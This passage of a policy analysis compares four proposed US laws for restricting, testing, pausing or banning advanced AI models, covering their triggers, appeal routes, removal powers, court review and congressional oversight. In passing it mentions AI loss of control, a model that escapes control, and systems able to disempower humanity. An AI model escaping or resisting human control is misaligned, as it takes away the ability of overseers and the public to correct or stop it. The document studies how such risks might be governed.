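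Congress would also make this the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over any other order on that ground. The rule is meant to prevent improvised measures like the June export controls on Anthropic, but officials might avoid it by giving a different reason. The Commerce letter in June, for example, relied on military intelligence and emerging technology. The rule could also conflict with the Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills unchanged, because another law would override the rule only if it expressly mentioned it.

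The bill also allows Commerce to raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

States have objected more to another part of the bill, which would stop them from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. Trahan has since changed her position. Under the changes she summarized on 19 November, states could keep stronger laws and the bill would override only weaker ones, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the bill may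 lose its Republican author.

### Approval before release

The two remaining bills would put the government between a developer and its customers.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI models. The bill, S. 2938, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). CongressDocket's summary says it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The tests would look for dangers such as loss of control, use by an adversary as a weapon and threats to infrastructure. The text on Congress.wiki bars a company from releasing such a model unless it has complied with the programme, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. Compliance means taking part and handing over information, so a bad result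 would be known to the department but would not by itself stop a release.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. The House bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train or modify such a system, or release one that was not already public. After that, developers would need federal approval before release (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Superintelligence would remain permanently illegal.

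The sponsors have defined superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes AI that matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes some models already on sale. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only AI that exceeds people across most domains. The House bill is closer to the press release, according to The Standard. The definition also covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which a regulator would have trouble proving before the system was built.

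An empty preparedness office normally leaves its powers unused, but because this bill ties the pause to staffing, the industry would stay shut down if a President left the department empty. A President who wanted AI development to resume would have a strong reason to fill the posts quickly, though perhaps with people who would approve everything.

The table compares the main powers in the four bills.

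| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Homeland Security, through CISA | Commerce | Energy | New Department of AI |
| Head | Secretary | Secretary, advised by an under secretary | Secretary | Cabinet secretary |
| Main power | Order a company to limit or shut down a system | Suspend development, release or internal use | Test models; penalise release without compliance | Ban superintelligence; approve other advanced systems |
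| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Work on a system at or above 10²⁵ operations |
| Appeal | Petition to the department within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Commerce hearing; trial court after a final order | Ordinary lawsuits | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Expiry | None for an order | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it | Ban permanent; pause ends when the department is ready |

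A separate House bill to create an AI department is at an earlier stage. It was introduced in June and has no cosponsors, according to AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters argue that companies cannot set and check their own rules. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The original FRONTIER Act meets the demand for audits and part of the demand for standards. Hawley and Blumenthal made a similar case in a letter urging a vote on their bill, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026). An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for themselves, went further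 and endorsed the Sanders-Casar ban.

The administration disagrees that new powers are necessary. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and the Associated Press reports that he encourages "self-policing". His June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation with burdensome rules. Their most serious argument is that a pause on American companies alone would give Chinese developers time to catch up. This argument applies fully to the Sanders-Casar bill, but it is weaker against a power to stop one dangerous model for a few weeks, because a developer whose model escapes control does not gain much of a lead.

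Developers would like one national rule in place of many state ones, and the original FRONTIER Act would give them that for catastrophic risk. It would also give them written reasons and a hearing, to protect them from another surprise like the June letter. But a federal evaluator with access to everything would be a much heavier burden than the voluntary accord, and the Associated Press notes that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

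A 2010 Senate bill would have let the President order emergency measures on privately owned computer networks. The American Civil Liberties Union and other civil liberties groups worried that the bill's powers were vague and could be used to cut people off from lawful communication. The sponsors later added an explicit ban on shutting down the internet, but Congress did not pass the bill.

The Kill Switch Act raises a similar concern. Companies would have to be able to suspend any user whom the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law, or even the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, the secretary could order those suspensions. The orders would have to be proportionate, but only the company could appeal, so a researcher or journalist who lost access would have no right under the bill to challenge the decision.

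### Who could be fired?

All four bills would give the power to a cabinet secretary, whom the Senate confirms and the President can dismiss. The Senate would have less influence over the technical experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules, license the evaluators and receive the incident reports. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote and could issue an emergency order over their objection. The 2024 Senate bill gave a comparable official a stronger position.

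Senate confirmation is only a partial safeguard, because Presidents can use acting officials. CISA, which would handle shutdown orders under Lieu's bill, was on its third acting director in 2026. Congress could allow only confirmed officials to sign an order, but then nobody could sign one during a vacancy.

Some Democrats would prefer an agency independent of the White House. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has proposed an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In the past, a President could dismiss the leaders of an independent agency only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935 and ended it in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress can still require a board with members from both parties and staggered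 terms, but a President who disliked the board's decisions could dismiss its members.

Defenders of the President's power to remove officials say that voters can vote against a President but cannot hold an unelected board responsible. This argument is persuasive for a shutdown order, which might close a service that millions of people depend on. It is less persuasive for the technical finding behind the order, because voters cannot judge a test they have not seen. A President who could replace the testers could also get the finding he wanted, to spare a friendly company or punish an unfriendly one. The Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic shows why developers might worry about being punished.

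Congress cannot easily protect the testers' jobs now, but it could pass a law requiring each evaluation to be sent to Congress on the day it is finished, so that dismissing the testers later would not suppress it. The FRONTIER Act sends evaluators' reports only to Commerce and the developer, although the largest developers must publish a redacted version within 30 days.

### How quickly could a judge look?

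The two shutdown bills have nearly opposite weaknesses. The Kill Switch Act lets a company immediately challenge a shutdown order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The company also has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request is denied if officials do not answer within five days. The order stays in force in the meantime, though the court could presumably suspend it under its ordinary powers. But the order has no end date, and the bill does not specify when the secretary must lift it.

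The FRONTIER Act limits every order but delays court review. Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on day 0. The company has until day 10 to request a hearing, and Commerce has 30 days from the request to decide, which could take until day 40. The order itself can run until day 45. Until Commerce issues a final order, a court may hear only a claim that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. If Commerce never issued a final order, no court could review whether the evidence had justified the provisional order. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an order of the same length under this bill could have ended without any court reviewing the evidence for it.

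After a final order, the company can sue in the federal trial court in Washington. The judge may overturn the order if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious" or breaks the law. The judge usually checks that officials considered the important evidence and explained their reasoning, rather than reassessing how dangerous the model is. That suits a technical dispute, provided the judge gets to see the evidence.

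Much of the evidence might be secret, especially if it comes from the NSA. Courts already have ways to deal with this. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but that the government could withhold the classified part. Secret evidence need not slow a case down much. In January 2025, one week after hearing arguments, the Supreme Court upheld the law that threatened to ban TikTok, without relying on the classified material the government had filed.

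The FRONTIER Act would go further than the *Ralls* decision by requiring officials at the Commerce hearing to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no stated exception for secrets. This favors the developer, but it might discourage Commerce from using the NSA's best evidence. A safer rule would let lawyers with security clearances see the secret part and give a judge access to all the information within days of the first order.

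### Auditing the government

Both shutdown bills provide for much closer inspection of companies than of the officials who give the orders. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress after each order but sets no deadline. The FRONTIER Act does better by requiring that four congressional committees receive every order and its basis within three days, and a summary of all orders every six months. Commerce would also have to publish final orders, with redactions.

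Neither bill requires anyone outside the department to check afterwards whether a shutdown was justified. The Government Accountability Office could do this. Only Congress can remove its head, the Comptroller General, so the President could not fire the Comptroller General over an unfavorable review. For the same reason, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the office cannot carry out executive tasks, so it could not order a shutdown itself. The FRONTIER Act gives the office the smaller job of reporting each year on the market for licensed evaluators.

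State attorneys general would be another outside check. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could receive incident reports and sue developers that broke the transparency and evaluation rules, which would help if a federal administration chose not to sue. They could not challenge or enforce an emergency order.

The evaluators would be hard to hold responsible. The bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless someone proves that their wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Few firms would accept the work without some protection, but this protection is so broad that their main reason to work carefully would be the threat of losing their licence, which Commerce would control.

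### Which committee would be in charge?

The House bills have gone to different committees. Homeland Security has the Kill Switch Act, and Oversight and Government Reform has the House version of the superintelligence ban. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that Energy and Commerce shares Trahan and Obernolte's bill with the science committee. No House committee has more than one of these bills, so none is in a position to notice, for example, that two of them might contradict each other. In the Senate, the commerce committee has both the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Senate version of the ban.

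Solender reported that Lieu privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders. Such a committee usually holds hearings and investigates, but other committees write the laws. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against it, but Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled it out as of October. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not stated a view.

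Congress has used a joint committee to oversee a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both chambers and, unusually for a joint committee, could send them bills. The Atomic Energy Commission was legally required to keep it "fully and currently informed", so a small group of legislators could follow secret work closely for years. But the committee came to promote nuclear power as well as oversee it, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI could build similar expertise, but it could also be tempted to favour the industry, especially if its members came from districts that depend on AI companies or data centres.

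The new Democratic majorities can create committees without the President, but they cannot easily pass these bills if he opposes them. With 56 senators, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. In the House, where they have won at least 259 seats, an override would take about 31 Republicans if everyone voted.

Lieu hopes to pass his bill before 3 January to avoid the wait. PolicyRisk listed at least 11 cosponsors for it by early October, including two Republicans. House Democrats elected Lieu chairman of their caucus on 18 November. On 4 December, the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had still not agreed on which ideas should go into a final law or whether it should override state laws.
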